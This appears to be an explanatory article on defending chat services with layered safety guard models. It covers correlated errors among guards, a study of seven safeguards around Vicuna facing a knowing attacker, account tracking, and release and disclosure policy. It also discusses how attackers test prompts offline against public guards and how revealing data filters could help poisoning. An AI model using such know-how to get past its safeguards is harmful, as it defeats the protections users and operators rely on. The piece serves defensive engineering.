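$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. Suppose each guard misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% do, and with a correlation of 1 the second guard adds nothing.

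Guards built on the same model are likely to tend to miss the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

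The result suggests that brand names are a poor guide to how much models differ, though it comes from exam questions rather than safety decisions. Sangfor built its guard on Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, so that guard may share weaknesses with Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, cites a study in which combining different models made them fail together less often, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The paper recommends measuring how much the models' errors overlap, and doing so again whenever a model changes.

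Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured what layering safeguards adds. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. One was a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and the others included simple text filters, probes of Vicuna's internal activity and an instruction that encouraged it to refuse. The simulated attacker knew which defences it faced.

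| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six defences made no measurable difference to how often attacks succeeded, and it more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts. Those prompts were deliberately close in subject to harmful ones, so refusal rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversation. But the seven defences together also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from another collection.

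Of the 100 prompts in the table, the stack refused 23 that none of its seven safeguards had refused alone, partly because some safeguards change what the others receive. A service therefore has to test the complete system rather than add up the results for each safeguard.

The guard's 3% also depends on the kind of attack. A different kind succeeded in 19% of attempts against the same guard, even though the attacker made far fewer tries.

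The choice of main model also affects how often attacks succeed. Without any safeguards, the original attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 and 74 of 100 to Vicuna, which refuses less readily. Both models are old and small, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. A service that can choose its main model may still gain more from one that refuses well than from a second guard.

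Running a lightweight classifier to select what the guard reads, as OpenAI does, saves computing power, but an attack gets through if either model misses it. If the classifier selects 95% of violations and the guard catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. In some cases, OpenAI also runs its internal guard in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and the company can still step in if the guard finds a problem.

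### Account records and shared reports

Account history is the closest equivalent to a sender's reputation in spam filtering. An attacker can't learn it from the guard's weights or erase it by rewording a request. OpenAI's guide describes how a service can combine a guard with Osprey, ROOST's open-source rules engine. Osprey applies fixed rules to events, using information beyond the text, and calls the guard for ambiguous cases.

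Counting blocks by account can make the guard's mistakes much easier to manage. Suppose a service has 20,000 honest users who each send 50 messages a week, and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of those messages. That is 10,000 wrong blocks a week, too many for a small team to review. But if the errors are independent, only about three honest users a week will have five or more messages blocked.

In practice, the errors will cluster in certain accounts. A crime novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses may reach five blocks in an afternoon, so the count is better for choosing which accounts to review than for closing them automatically. It also won't catch someone who has tested every request offline against an identical guard. Private changes to the guard help because the service will then block some requests that passed those tests, and its operator can see the blocks.

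Sending limits on new accounts work well against people who need volume. A limit of 50 messages a day forces someone who wants 5,000 fake reviews to use 100 accounts for a day or one account for 100 days. It hardly affects someone who needs a single answer, and it annoys honest heavy users.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but they exclude people without the right documents or a bank card. They may also deter someone who wants to ask privately about an illness or a violent partner, and the service has to protect the records it collects. The checks are easier to justify for a few sensitive uses than for ordinary chat.

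Providers could also share abuse reports, as email providers share blocklists. The least intrusive way is to share examples of attacks without saying who sent them. Sangfor already does something similar with its own customers, who report what the guard missed so that the company can improve its product. One bank, for example, reported requests for help with gambling.

Services could share the identities of suspected abusers to stop them from moving from one service to another. But one service's mistake could lock an honest person out of many others, and a malicious participant could submit false reports. Such a scheme would need an appeals process and an expiry date for each report.

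### What can the developer do?

Zingg and colleagues advise considering a model's weights, training data and training code separately. They suggest that open weights and code with closed data may suit some uses best. A service needs a guard model's weights to run it. An attacker who already has the weights would learn relatively little more from the training data, though the data may show which cases the training covered poorly.

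Publishing the guard's training data would help services that want to fine-tune it, because mixing in some of the original examples makes fine-tuning less likely to erase what the guard learned from them. But the data may contain private or copyrighted text, and publishing it exposes the developer to lawsuits. Releasing a carefully checked sample would be a reasonable compromise. Training code is easier to review than weights, but Zingg and colleagues warn that revealing how a developer filters its data can help someone get poisoned examples past the filter.

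A developer could delay each release and use the newest version only on its own service for a few months. An attacker with the public copy would then be studying an outdated version of the developer's guard. But small services would be running the same version the attacker has, so a delay mainly protects the developer.

Regular updates would do more for everyone else. A fixed schedule lets services plan their testing, though the fix for a serious flaw shouldn't have to wait for the next date. The updates might not need to be large, since Yang and colleagues change only a small part of their guard's parameters each time. However, announcing a fix also reveals to attackers that the previous version has a weakness, so services that don't install the fix are left worse off.

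A disclosure programme lets people who find a flaw report it privately, and gives the developer time to retrain the model before the details become public. If retraining takes a day, as at Sangfor, most of the time before publication can go to helping services install the new version. The developer has to pay people to check the reports, and perhaps pay those who send them.

Developers can also publish tests for new threats, as Ming and colleagues did for the six threats in their study. Any service can then use the tests to check its guard. The tests become less informative if developers later train on them, as may have happened with the public prompts in Young's study.

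### Is a public guard better than none?

A small service may not have the money or staff to build its own guard, so without a public one it may have no guard at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results strongly favour using the public guard over having none. It cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, even though the attacker knew about it. Vicuna alone gave harmful answers to 7% of undisguised harmful requests, and with the guard it gave none.

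Publishing the guard would cancel out that benefit only if it helped attackers enormously. The other attack succeeded 19% of the time, so a determined attacker can do much better than 3%. But without a guard, only the main model's refusals would have stopped any of those attempts.

For many services, the bigger problem will be the harmless requests that the guard blocks. A company could instead use another provider's private guard, which attackers can't download, but it would have to pay for the service and share its users' messages with that provider.

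### Three changes for a small chat service

Consider a homework-help chatbot with 20,000 users and two engineers. It runs a public guard exactly as downloaded, checks only the users' messages and keeps no record of what it blocks. These are the three changes the evidence supports most, in order:

| Change | Record against spam | Evidence for guards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Update the guard regularly | Strong | Good: guards learn new attacks quickly from examples | Finding and labelling examples |
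| 2. Track blocks by account and limit new accounts | Strong | Little direct measurement | Privacy and wrongly suspended users |
| 3. Check replies with a guard built on a different base | Strong for varied layers | Mixed: extra layers often add little | Computing power and more refusals |

The engineers don't need Sangfor's system to make the first change. They could keep a private set of 500 test conversations, half of them harmful, and add examples of anything the guard misses. Each month they would test the newest public guards on this set and switch if one did clearly better. With 250 harmful examples, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for a guard that catches 90% of them, so the test would reveal a ten-point drop but would not reliably detect a two-point drop. If the guard takes a written policy, they can also edit the policy between updates and run the same test.

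Tracking accounts would probably be quicker to set up, but it comes second because an attacker who tests prompts offline against the same guard model may never be blocked, and because the evidence for tracking comes almost entirely from email. The engineers should delete the tracking records after a fixed period and read the conversation before suspending anyone.

They can run the reply check for two weeks without letting it block anything. If it finds harmful replies that the existing guard missed and flags few harmless ones, blocking is worth turning on. If it mostly flags ordinary chemistry and history homework, they should leave blocking off.

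Fine-tuning might make the guard more accurate on homework questions, but it can wait, because the engineers first need enough labelled examples for training and a test set to check that the guard still catches what it did before.
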